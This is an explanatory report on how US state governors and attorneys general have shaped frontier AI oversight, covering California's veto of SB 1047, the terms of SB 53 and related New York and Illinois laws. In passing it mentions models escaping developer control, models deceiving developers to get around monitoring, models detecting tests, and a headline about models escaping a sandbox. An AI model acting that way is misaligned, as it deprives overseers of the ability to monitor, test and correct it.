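# How US governors and attorneys general have shaped the oversight of frontier AI

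## What governors and attorneys general can do about frontier AI

Frontier AI refers to the large general-purpose models that are the most capable and cost the most to train, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Congress has passed no general law on the safety of these models, and much of the binding oversight comes from a few states, chiefly California, New York and Illinois. Governors there sign or veto bills, and attorneys general, the states' chief lawyers, can take companies to court.

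The state laws deal with rare and very large harms. California's law covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must result from a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

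### Frontier models and the companies that train them

Other states have adopted the definition of a frontier model in California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), part of a public archive of AI laws, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, or a hundred trillion trillion arithmetic steps. A foundation model is trained on a broad data set, produces general output and can be adapted to many different tasks. Later rounds of training count towards the total, so a developer cannot stay below the threshold by splitting training into stages.

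An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, can do roughly 10^15 such operations a second, so ten thousand of them at full speed would need nearly four months to reach the threshold. The law firm McDermott, in *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, traces the threshold to Executive Order 14110, President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which used it to decide which models fell under federal reporting requirements.

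A second threshold separates large frontier developers from the rest. These are companies that train frontier models and, together with their affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the state duties fall on them. *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, by the law firm Latham & Watkins, calls the thresholds in California, New York and Illinois "materially identical". A hospital or bank that only uses someone else's model falls outside these thresholds, as does a start-up that builds an app on one; Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) states this explicitly for New York.

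Few companies still develop frontier AI. In *AI Chip Users* (2026), the research group Epoch AI names the five developers it believes had the most computing power in 2025 and 2026: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. All five are American, partly because Epoch AI began with the industry it knew best. It also counts the leading Chinese laboratories as frontier developers.

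Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections that the number of models above the threshold will grow from a handful today to about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. California's legislators allowed for such growth in SB 53, which requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether the law's definitions need to change.

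### Why the states act

Eleven AI bills came out of committee in Congress in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious bills on frontier AI that existed by 4 December. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to run a system of evaluations, and would let the government block dangerous models. None would displace stronger state laws. Only the SAFE AI Act, the strictest, has a Republican backer. Most of its measures would start 18 months after passage, which would be the second half of 2028 if Congress passed it early in 2027.

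The Trump administration has opposed state regulation of frontier AI, but it has introduced measures of its own without waiting for Congress to pass a law. In June 2026 it set up a voluntary scheme under which companies give the government access to models before release, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state, international and industry rules by the Washington think tank CSIS. More recently, a White House task force on superintelligence gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, as Hashim and colleagues note. A later president could drop either measure without a vote in Congress.

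State law is harder to drop, and it also applies to companies outside the state. Crowell & Moring reads the text of the three state laws as covering any developer whose models people in California, New York or Illinois can use, wherever the company has its offices. In practice, that includes every major frontier developer in the world. A company could avoid these laws only by giving up some of its largest markets.

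In November 2026, a bipartisan council of the National Governors Association published principles that would leave national and international risks from AI development to the federal government, while states would protect their residents and govern how people use AI. Read strictly, this division would make the federal government responsible for most of what SB 53 covers. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *'Humans must stay in control'* that the council also wants independent safety reviews of advanced models and a say for the states before Congress acts.

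Preemption occurs when federal law, which the Constitution makes supreme, displaces state law. It is express when Congress writes it into a statute, and implied when a company cannot obey both laws or when the state law frustrates the federal law's purpose. This definition follows the National Association of Attorneys General's *Preemption*, which ranks preemption among the most important issues that attorneys general litigate. How far Congress or a president may go in overriding state AI laws is a separate constitutional dispute.

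### The governor's powers

All fifty governors can veto a whole bill, and legislatures can usually override a veto only with a supermajority, according to the National Governors Association's *Powers and Authority*. The Book of the States' *The Governors* (2019) lists the requirement as two-thirds of elected members in California, three-quarters in Alaska and a bare majority in Alabama, where the votes that passed a bill are enough to override the veto. A veto stops a law without putting anything in its place. Governors in 44 states can strike single lines from a budget, according to Ballotpedia's *Line item veto authority over state budgets*, but they can't use this power to remove one clause from an AI safety bill they otherwise like. A few governors also have an amendatory veto, which lets them propose changes to a bill's text.

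The threat of a veto often influences legislation more than the veto itself. Legislators tend to make concessions early because an override needs many members of the governor's own party to vote against their leader, according to the textbook chapter in Ulearngo's *Governors In Charge*. The threat therefore lets a governor change a bill's wording as well as block it. This bargaining mostly happens in private, so the bill that reaches the governor may not show who softened it. New York has a more open form of bargaining, the chapter amendment, in which legislators agree to pass changes later in return for the governor's signature now.

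A governor who signs a bill can attach a signing message giving the reasons for approval, known in New York as an approval memo. The governor can use it to explain how they read the law, ask for a follow-up bill or tell Congress what a national standard should contain. The message cannot change the statute, and developers have no duty to obey it. It is useful evidence of what the governor wanted, but governors also write these messages for voters and the industry.

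A governor can issue an executive order without a vote, and can use it to direct state agencies, reorganise them or set up a commission. MultiState's *Governors 101* notes that such orders have become more common where governors cannot get legislation passed. In September 2026, Newsom issued an order that sought to increase oversight of AI, and Virginia's Abigail Spanberger issued one that tightened standards for data centres, as Teale (2026) reported in *Governors take major actions on AI*. Except in emergencies, an executive order binds the state's own agencies but not private companies. During the COVID-19 pandemic, governors used emergency powers to restrict businesses directly, and courts in several states later overturned some of those restrictions.

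Governors usually get around that limit through purchasing. States buy a lot of software, and a governor can tell agencies to buy AI only from vendors that meet certain conditions, such as disclosing how they test their models. Like contract terms, these conditions bind only companies that want the state's business. The pressure on a frontier developer depends on the state's share of its sales, which is probably small for the largest developers.

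Agencies can write rules that bind companies only where the legislature has authorized them to, and the authority granted varies considerably by state. In California, frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, which may decide that a federal reporting standard can replace the state's. New York went further and gave rule-making authority to a new office in its Department of Financial Services, as Pozza, Scott and White (2026) describe in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. In Illinois, the emergency management agency shares enforcement with the attorney general.

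Governors appoint many agency heads, and in many states the governor's office also reviews draft rules, so a governor continues to influence an AI law for years after signing it. In a 2015 article on how governors run the executive branch, the legal scholar Miriam Seifter argues that they use this control to shape national policy by directing agencies to support or oppose federal policy. She also argues that state institutions do little to check them. Her examples are immigration, the environment and health care, but state oversight of frontier AI also fits the pattern well.

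### The attorney general's powers

An attorney general can investigate a company, sue it on the state's behalf and supervise charities, whose assets the law protects for the public. The power over charities is relevant to frontier AI because OpenAI began as a nonprofit. The National Association of Attorneys General's *What Attorneys General Do* also lists proposing legislation and representing the state in court, which includes defending a state AI law against a federal challenge.

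An attorney general does not need a new AI statute to act. The office can sue under older, general laws, such as those on public nuisance and unfair competition, as soon as there is evidence of harm. But it mostly acts after harm has occurred, and against one company at a time. A contested case produces no order until a judge agrees, which can take years. A settlement is quicker and can hold a company to promises that no legislature has voted on, although it binds no other company.

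An attorney general can also choose not to enforce a law. The Illinois frontier AI law contains no private right of action, as McDermott points out, so an injured resident cannot sue under it. If the attorney general and the emergency agency both declined to act on a violation, the duty would go unenforced.

Voters elect the attorney general in 43 states, according to the National Association of Attorneys General. The governor appoints the attorney general in Alaska, Hawaii, New Hampshire, New Jersey and Wyoming, while the legislature chooses in Maine and the state Supreme Court in Tennessee. California, New York and Illinois elect theirs, so in each of these states the governor who bargained over a frontier AI law and the attorney general who enforces it in court answer separately to voters. The two may belong to different parties or be rivals within the same one, and a company that has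 reached an understanding with the governor has no assurance that the attorney general will respect it.

### Brakes, accelerants and testbeds

State executives (governors, attorneys general and the agencies under them) have so many tools that a list of bills signed and vetoed is a poor guide to what they did for safety. In most states a bill becomes law if the governor takes no action, so a signature is weak evidence of the governor's effect. Two comparisons give a better estimate of a state executive's effect.

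If a duty, a penalty or a deadline was in the bill the legislature passed but not in the law that took effect, the executive is the likely reason. It is also useful to compare the law with what developers already did voluntarily. In May 2024, before any of the three state laws existed, leading AI companies signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments. CSIS finds the same four elements in those commitments and in the state bills: a safety framework (a document on how the developer assesses and limits catastrophic risk), its publication, risk assessment and risk mitigation. California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" such frameworks, but complained that the reporting was inconsistent and that not every developer did enough of it.

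A law that turns companies' voluntary practices into legal duties still has an effect, because companies can no longer lawfully drop those practices when a competitor gets ahead. SB 53 also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, which gives the documents companies publish a legal weight they lacked before. Even so, such a law changes less than a first reading suggests.

The results point to one of three roles. A brake is a state executive who blocks, delays or weakens safety policy. An accelerant is one who makes that policy stricter or earlier than it would otherwise have been. A testbed is a state whose policy produces evidence or text that other governments use.

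If a veto threat weakens a bill before it passes, the first comparison finds no difference and misses the governor's role. The second can understate a law's effect, because companies sometimes adopt a practice when they see a law coming. Where there is a record of the negotiations or of earlier drafts, it should count for more than the final text alone.

The testbed label also needs care. CSIS calls the states "laboratories of democracy" and observes that the strictest bills failed while those closer to industry practice became law. That is good evidence about which bills can pass, but there is much less evidence about which laws prevent harm. Illinois legislators adopted California's definitions in 2026, before anyone had results from California's law. California's emergency office is not due to publish its first annual summary of incidents until January 2027.

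One act can fill more than one role. Newsom acted as a brake in 2024 when he vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and much stronger California bill. He then convened experts to draft a policy framework, and SB 53 was meant to carry out its recommendations. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described SB 53 as "much narrower than its predecessor", but it became law and Illinois used it as a model. People who think SB 1047 would have worked will see the veto as a greater loss than those who think the bill would have failed in practice or in court.

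Governors can affect the pace of safety policy and the pace of AI development separately. A governor who vetoes a safety bill slows the policy and leaves developers freer than they would have been. A governor can also speed up safety policy with little effect on the pace of development. SB 53, for example, requires large developers to publish, assess and report, but it does not tell anyone to stop training a model. Spanberger's order on data centres shows the reverse case, because stricter standards for the buildings might slow the growth of computing power without setting any rules about what the models inside can do.

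## California's veto of SB 1047 in 2024

State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It would have required developers of the largest AI models to test them for catastrophic dangers and take reasonable care to prevent those dangers. Both chambers passed it by wide margins in August, and Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

### What the bill required

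The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), defined a "covered model" as one trained using more than 10^26 operations, the threshold SB 53 later adopted, with computing power that cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. A company that fine-tuned someone else's covered model (trained it further on additional data) also counted as a developer if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million. No model had reached the $100 million threshold by August 2024, according to ABC News' *California advances landmark legislation to regulate large AI models*, so the duties would have applied to the next generation of models.

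Most of those duties depended on the definition of "critical harm", which covered four kinds of harm that a model might cause or materially enable:

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, with mass casualties
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, if the model carried out the attack or gave precise instructions for it
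- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model acting with limited human oversight, if the same conduct by a person would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence
- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity

Unlike SB 53, the bill gave no number for mass casualties. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, so a developer would not have been responsible if its model repeated a public textbook.

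Before training began, a developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down promptly, and adopt a written safety and security protocol. The protocol, an early form of the safety framework in later state laws, had to set out the tests for critical harm, explain how those tests allowed for later changes to the model, and state when the developer would order a shutdown. It also had to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the developer was following it. The developer had to publish a redacted copy and show the attorney general the full version on request.

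Critics called the shutdown requirement a "kill switch." It covered training runs and any copies the developer controlled, but not copies that other people had downloaded. This distinction matters for open models, which anyone can download and modify.

The bill's strictest provision would have prohibited developers from releasing a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, or using it internally for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance. Developers would not have needed a licence or advance approval. They would have judged the risk themselves, after tests recorded in enough detail for others to repeat, and a court could have reviewed that judgement later.

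From January 2026, SB 1047 would have required each developer to hire an outside auditor every year and publish a redacted version of the audit report. A senior executive would also have had to sign an annual statement of compliance. Developers would have had 72 hours to tell the attorney general about a safety incident, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numerical parameters that determine how it behaves) or a serious failure of its controls. The bill would have protected employees, contractors and unpaid advisers from retaliation if they took concerns to the attorney general or the Labor Commissioner. Operators of large computing clusters would have had to check the identity of any customer who bought enough computing power to train a covered model.

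The bill would have let the attorney general sue over violations and seek an injunction before any harm occurred. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or created an imminent threat to public safety, the fine could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30% for a later violation. For a model just above the bill's cost threshold, those maximums would have been about $10 million and $30 million.

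A nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved the rules and guidance that the state's Government Operations Agency issued under the law, including annual updates to the computing threshold and binding standards for auditors. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) described the board as overseeing the development of large models. This overstates its role, since it could not have approved or stopped a model. The governor would have appointed five of the members, subject to Senate confirmation, and could have removed those five at will.

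### The votes and the lobbying

The Senate first passed the bill in May by 32 votes to 1 (Bustamante 2024, *California Governor vetoes AI safety bill*). In August Wiener substantially amended it in response to industry advice, dropping a penalty for perjury and a proposed regulator, the Frontier Model Division. The Assembly then passed the bill by 48 to 16, and the Senate approved the amended version by 30 to 9. Wiener's office announced slightly different totals, 49 to 15 in the Assembly (*Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*) and 29 to 9 in the Senate (*Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*), probably because California legislators can add or change votes after the roll call. The Senate vote was large enough to override a veto, but the Assembly's 48 votes were six short of the 54 needed.

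OpenAI and Anthropic wrote letters about the bill on 21 August and came to opposite conclusions. OpenAI (2024) opposed it, mainly arguing that weapons risks are a national security matter and that the federal government should therefore regulate frontier models. It also warned that the bill would drive engineers out of California. OpenAI wrote much about who should regulate but very little about which of the bill's safety duties were wrong. A supporter of the bill asked in *SB 1047 Final Takes and Also AB 3211* whether OpenAI would back an otherwise identical federal law.

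In a letter to Newsom, Anthropic (2024) said the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that it was not certain. It had requested changes in July and thought the new version was about halfway between the original and what it wanted. Anthropic liked the requirement that companies adopt a safety protocol and be honest about it, because some had no such policy and others had been vague about theirs. It was still concerned about injunctions before any harm occurred and about ambiguous audit rules. The Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024) listed Anthropic among the bill's supporters, although the company did not ask Newsom in its letter to sign the bill.

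Anthropic agreed with OpenAI that federal regulation might be best in theory but doubted that Congress would act in time, and Congress still has not acted.

Google and Meta also opposed the bill. In letters quoted in The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI* (2024), Meta said the bill would "deter AI innovation in California", and Google predicted that California would become one of the world's least favourable places to develop AI. Y Combinator, a company that funds start-ups, and more than 130 start-up founders signed a letter against the bill. Ghaffary (2024) reported that OpenAI, Y Combinator and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had registered lobbyists working on the bill.

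A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce asked Newsom to veto the bill, arguing that it required "unrealistic guarantees" and imposed liability "regardless of culpability" (CalChamber, 2024). The bill's text doesn't support either description. Developers would have had to take reasonable care, and a court judging that care would have considered the quality of the company's protocol, whether the company followed it, and how it compared with other developers' protocols.

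Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had a better objection. Its president, Mark Surman, argued in Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California’s AI bill* (2024) that a developer who had done the proper tests could still be liable if someone else modified the model and caused harm. The bill did require developers to plan for such modifications. But because of a drafting problem, the bill, read literally, counted a lightly fine-tuned copy as derived from the original model only if the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million, which left unclear who was responsible for the cheap modifications that worried Mozilla most. Since nobody can recall an open model after release, a cautious company might have decided not to publish one.

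Eight Democratic members of Congress from California wrote to Newsom on 15 August, before the Assembly had voted, to ask him to veto the bill. Government Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill* called this "an admittedly unusual move". Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, led the group, which also included Anna Eshoo, Ro Khanna, Scott Peters, Tony Cárdenas, Ami Bera, Nanette Barragán and Lou Correa. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker, separately called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed", according to Fortune (2024). Opposition from so many prominent Democrats reduced the political risk to Newsom of vetoing a bill that most Democratic legislators had supported.

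Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) still opposed the bill after the August amendments, though they liked the whistleblower protections and the new public reporting requirements. They argued that controls on the physical tools for making weapons would do more good, and that California could not stop someone in another state from releasing an open model that Californians could download.

The bill's supporters were just as varied. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), a statement from the bill's co-sponsors, names several large unions, the National Organization for Women, Elon Musk and more than 120 employees of frontier AI companies. Among AI researchers, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, supported the bill, while Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, opposed it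 (Fortune, 2024).

### Newsom's reasons

Newsom's first objection was that the bill used cost and computing power, rather than a system's actual risks, to decide which models to regulate. The bill used both, since size decided which developers had to run tests and the results decided what they had to do about critical harm. From 2027 the Government Operations Agency would also have had to update the computing threshold every year so that the law applied to models posing a significant risk. In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, addressed to Lofgren, Wiener (2024) defended the focus on the largest models because they had "the greatest potential for both benefit and harm". Newsom seems to have since accepted regulating by size, as SB 53 also relies on a computing threshold.

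Newsom also warned that smaller, specialised models might become as dangerous as the ones the bill covered, or more so, and that the law could give the public "a false sense of security". This was a real weakness, because the agency could have lowered the computing threshold but not the $100 million minimum, which was fixed in the statute and rose with inflation. As computing gets cheaper, a model with the same abilities would eventually cost less than that and fall outside the law. The bill's only significant provision for smaller models let employees of a covered developer report a dangerous model of any size. The natural remedy was to cover more models, but Newsom did not ask for that. Many of the bill's opponents were already complaining about its burden on start-ups, which a wider bill would have increased.

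Newsom also wrote that the bill ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and instead applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions". A coalition of critics had similarly argued in August, in a letter published by the technology trade group NetChoice (2024), that the bill "regulates model development instead of misuse".

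The bill did not distinguish between uses, so a company that spent $100 million training a weather model would have needed the same protocol and annual audit as a chatbot developer. But the objection is weak for general-purpose models, because the same model can help one person write an email and another design a pathogen, and the developer cannot know in advance which request will come. Testing the model before release addresses that danger in a way that a rule for hospitals or banks does not. Wiener had also pointed out to Lofgren that California usually handles issues such as deepfakes, discrimination and election material in separate bills, and he listed several then before the legislature. Newsom signed a number of them that month.

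Fourth, he argued that rules should be based on evidence from an "empirical trajectory analysis", a study of how AI systems and their capabilities are developing, and that any framework had to keep pace with the technology. The eight members of Congress had likewise told him that methods for understanding and reducing AI risks were "still in their infancy".

Wiener called the suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd" in *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*. His letter to Lofgren had set out some of the evidence. OpenAI and Anthropic had both identified a potential threat that their models could help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and one expert who had tested a model intensively said that such tools had become "quite good" within a year. The National Institute of Standards and Technology had also published draft guidance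 on preventing misuse. Wiener argued that if legislators waited for standards to become completely clear, they would never pass anything.

In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) accepted that the nature and timing of the risks were uncertain but considered them probable enough to justify safety tests. They called the bill "remarkably light-touch" because it required no licence and let companies assess their own risks.

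In 2024 the evidence of the danger was better than the evidence of how to prevent it. That is a good reason not to write detailed technical rules, and SB 1047 contained few. Companies would have written their own safety protocols and reviewed them every year, with non-binding guidance from the state. Anthropic also considered the science immature, and so favoured rules that require a safety process without dictating its contents. The bill would also have produced some of the evidence Newsom wanted, through test records, incident reports and audits. The audit rules were the least flexible part, and he could have objected to those specifically.

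Newsom also conceded Wiener's point that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted", with clear and enforceable consequences for bad actors, and that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if Congress failed to act. He thereby rejected the main argument of both OpenAI and Lofgren, that the federal government should handle the issue. Lofgren nevertheless praised the veto and repeated her argument in the House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024).

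### What replaced the bill

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that three experts would help the state develop "workable guardrails" (California Governor's Office, *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI*, 2024). They were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley and Tino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. CalMatters (2024) had named Li, who publicly opposed SB 1047, among the bill's powerful critics. The group could advise the state but had no power to make a company test a model or disclose anything.

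Newsom also signed SB 896, which requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to assess threats from generative AI to critical infrastructure. The office was already studying energy with frontier AI companies, and he told it to examine water next and then communications. These assessments might help the state prepare for an attack, but the law placed no safety duties on developers. Neither did most of the other AI bills he signed that month, on subjects such as deepfakes, watermarks and the use of actors' likenesses, though one requires developers to publish information about their training data.

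The veto therefore delayed these requirements by about a year. California statutes passed in 2024 generally took effect in January 2025, so developers would have needed protocols and incident reporting from then on. The expert group published its final report in June 2025, and Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after the veto. Comparable duties began in January 2026. SB 53 dropped the outside audits and the ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models. It also dropped the shutdown requirement, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted, although that requirement returned to California's agenda in 2026.

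Newsom could probably have obtained a weaker bill without a veto. Wiener said he would have welcomed the governor's criticisms "during the legislative process when there was time to make changes". This is Wiener's side of the story, and private discussions may have left no record. But if Newsom did not raise his criticisms then, he made little use of the bargaining power that a veto threat gives a governor, and the August amendments were concessions to industry rather than to Newsom.

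The practical loss from the veto is harder to measure. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI already had voluntary policies similar to the protocols the bill required, so it would have changed most at companies without them, and it would have made all the companies answerable to the attorney general. Opponents might also have persuaded a court to block it. Newsom's concessions in the veto message limited the damage, because they would have made it awkward for him to reject a narrower bill the following year. Still, Anthropic had told him in August 2024 that serious misuse could become possible in as little as one to three years. On that estimate, a year's delay took up at least a third of the time available to prepare.

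## California's SB 53, signed in 2025

The three experts whom Newsom appointed after the veto published a draft report in March 2025 and a final version on 17 June. Senator Scott Wiener had already introduced SB 53, a modest bill on whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. His press release of 9 July, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, announced amendments that drew on the experts' recommendations and turned SB 53 into a transparency bill for the largest AI companies. Newsom signed it on 29 September, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

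### The expert group's report

In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) offered eight principles under the motto "trust but verify", but took no position on any particular bill. They reasoned that developers know the most about their own models, so the state can let them decide how to manage the risks, provided that they disclose what they do and outsiders can check it.

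Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 partly because he thought it lacked an empirical basis. The group agreed that evidence about the worst risks was incomplete, but it counted simulations, adversarial tests and the history of other industries as evidence, alongside observed harm. It argued that people can predict what a nuclear weapon would do without seeing one explode. On this point the group was closer to Wiener than to Newsom, who had appointed it. Because early rules may prove useless and waiting may allow damage, the group favoured starting with rules that produce evidence, such as disclosure and incident reporting.

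Evidence of the risks had also grown since the veto. In April 2025 OpenAI said its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. In May Anthropic said it had added stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Models could often detect tests, so test results might understate the danger.

The group used the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored 14 major developers, to show how little companies disclosed. The developers averaged 47% for information about risks, 31% for what they did to reduce those risks, and 15% for the effects of their models after release. But the group warned that disclosure is often not enough without verification, and cited tobacco companies that had suppressed independent research. It also noted that AI companies' terms of service often prohibit outside safety research,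 and supported a legal safe harbour for people who test models in the public interest.

SB 53 followed the group's advice on disclosure more closely than its advice on verification:

| The expert group's recommendation | What SB 53 contains |
|---|---|
| Publish safety practices and tests done before release | Safety frameworks and transparency reports |
| Publish how the company secures model weights | A required part of the framework |
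| Publish how the company obtained training data and how people use its models | Nothing on either |
| Have outsiders assess risks, and protect those who do | Disclosure of how far the developer used outside evaluators, but no duty to use them and no safe harbour |
| Protect whistleblowers | Protection for employees who work on the most serious risks |
| Report adverse events | Reports on four kinds of incident |
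| Allow thresholds to change with the technology | Yearly recommendations to the legislature |

Legislators copied several of the group's principles into the law's opening findings almost word for word. One principle listed whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public information sharing as key instruments of transparency. The law's version leaves out third-party evaluations.

### How the bill shrank before it passed

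Until September 2025, the bill contained a clause requiring outside audits. From 2030, large developers would have had to hire an independent auditor every year, and the auditor would have sent the attorney general a summary of the findings. CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), which reproduces successive versions of the text, shows the deleted clause.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the other late changes. Legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million. They removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and took away the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers. Companies' risk assessments of models used internally also became confidential.

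According to the committee, these changes answered opponents' concerns. Two business groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed the bill, and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it unless legislators amended it. OpenAI lobbied against it but asked California to strengthen the law in August 2026, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Anthropic was the only major AI company to support the bill publicly, according to Axios' *Newsom signs major California AI bill*. The final votes were 29 to 8 in the Senate and 45 to 7 in the Assembly, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips.

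Newsom's own changes to the bill are harder to identify. In the Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), Wiener thanked him for "working with us to refine the legislation". Wiener later said in KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* that they had worked hard on a bill that was meaningful and "that he would sign". No public list of the governor's requests exists, and the bill that passed does not show them because the bargaining ended before the final vote.

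### What developers must do

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The full text, archived by AGORA, lists ten subjects the framework must cover. They include the thresholds at which the developer considers a model potentially catastrophic, the safeguards it then applies, its use of outside assessors, and the risks of using its models inside the company. The law sets no standard for any of the ten, so a company could apparently meet the requirement on outside assessors by stating that it uses none.

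The developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It can therefore lawfully weaken a promise, and the public may not find out for a month.

Every frontier developer, including those below the revenue threshold, must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report includes the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They can put this information in a system card, the document on testing and safeguards that many companies already published with new models.

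A large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of its assessments of the risks from internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. The law doesn't require a public report for a model used only inside the company.

Developers also have to report critical safety incidents, which the law defines as any of these:

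- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, which requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk

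Only the last of these can happen without injury or enormous property loss. A theft of model weights that injured nobody would not qualify, even if a hostile government committed it.

The developer must report an incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can report incidents too. The office must review developers' reports, but SB 53 gives it no power to order a company to do anything in response. The reports are exempt from public-records requests. The office may share them with legislators and the governor, possibly with redactions, as CalMatters noted.

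The whistleblower rules protect "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or a superior if they reasonably believe that the company has broken the law or poses a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report. If an employee sues and shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

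These protections are strong but cover only a small group. An engineer who notices a danger but does not work on safety has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which covers reports of legal violations but may not cover reports of dangers that break no law. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) traced the narrow eligibility to late amendments.

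A large developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish a required document, makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. Only the attorney general can sue to recover the penalty. For any company over the revenue threshold, $1 million is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but they face no fine under SB 53 if they don't, because the penalty clause covers only large developers.

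The Department of Technology must consider, in its yearly review of the definitions, whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply to it, and whether outsiders can verify this. The department can only recommend changes, which the legislature would have to pass.

Several duties in SB 1047 have no counterpart in SB 53. The law firm ZwillGen and the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* list some of them, and a comparison of the two texts adds the rest:

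- safety procedures before training begins
- the ability to shut a model down
- reasonable care to prevent critical harm
- the ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk
- yearly outside audits and a signed statement of compliance
- giving the attorney general the unredacted safety protocol on request
- identity checks on customers who buy very large amounts of computing power

The deadline for incident reports went from 72 hours to 15 days, and fines no longer rise with the cost of training. SB 53 mentions "due care" only in its findings, where legislators acknowledge that collective safety will depend partly on it.

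### Newsom's signing message

In *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message*, Newsom (2025) presented the law as the product of the report he had requested after the veto. He wrote that it would let California "act quickly to protect public safety", which overstates a law that gives the state information but few powers to use it. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, quotes him saying, more frankly, that the bill "does a little, not enough".

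In his signing message, Governor Gavin Newsom wrote that if the federal government or Congress adopts standards that "maintain or exceed the protections in this bill", California will need to align its rules with them so that businesses do not face duplicate or conflicting requirements. He encouraged the legislature to do so while "maintaining the high bar established by SB 53".

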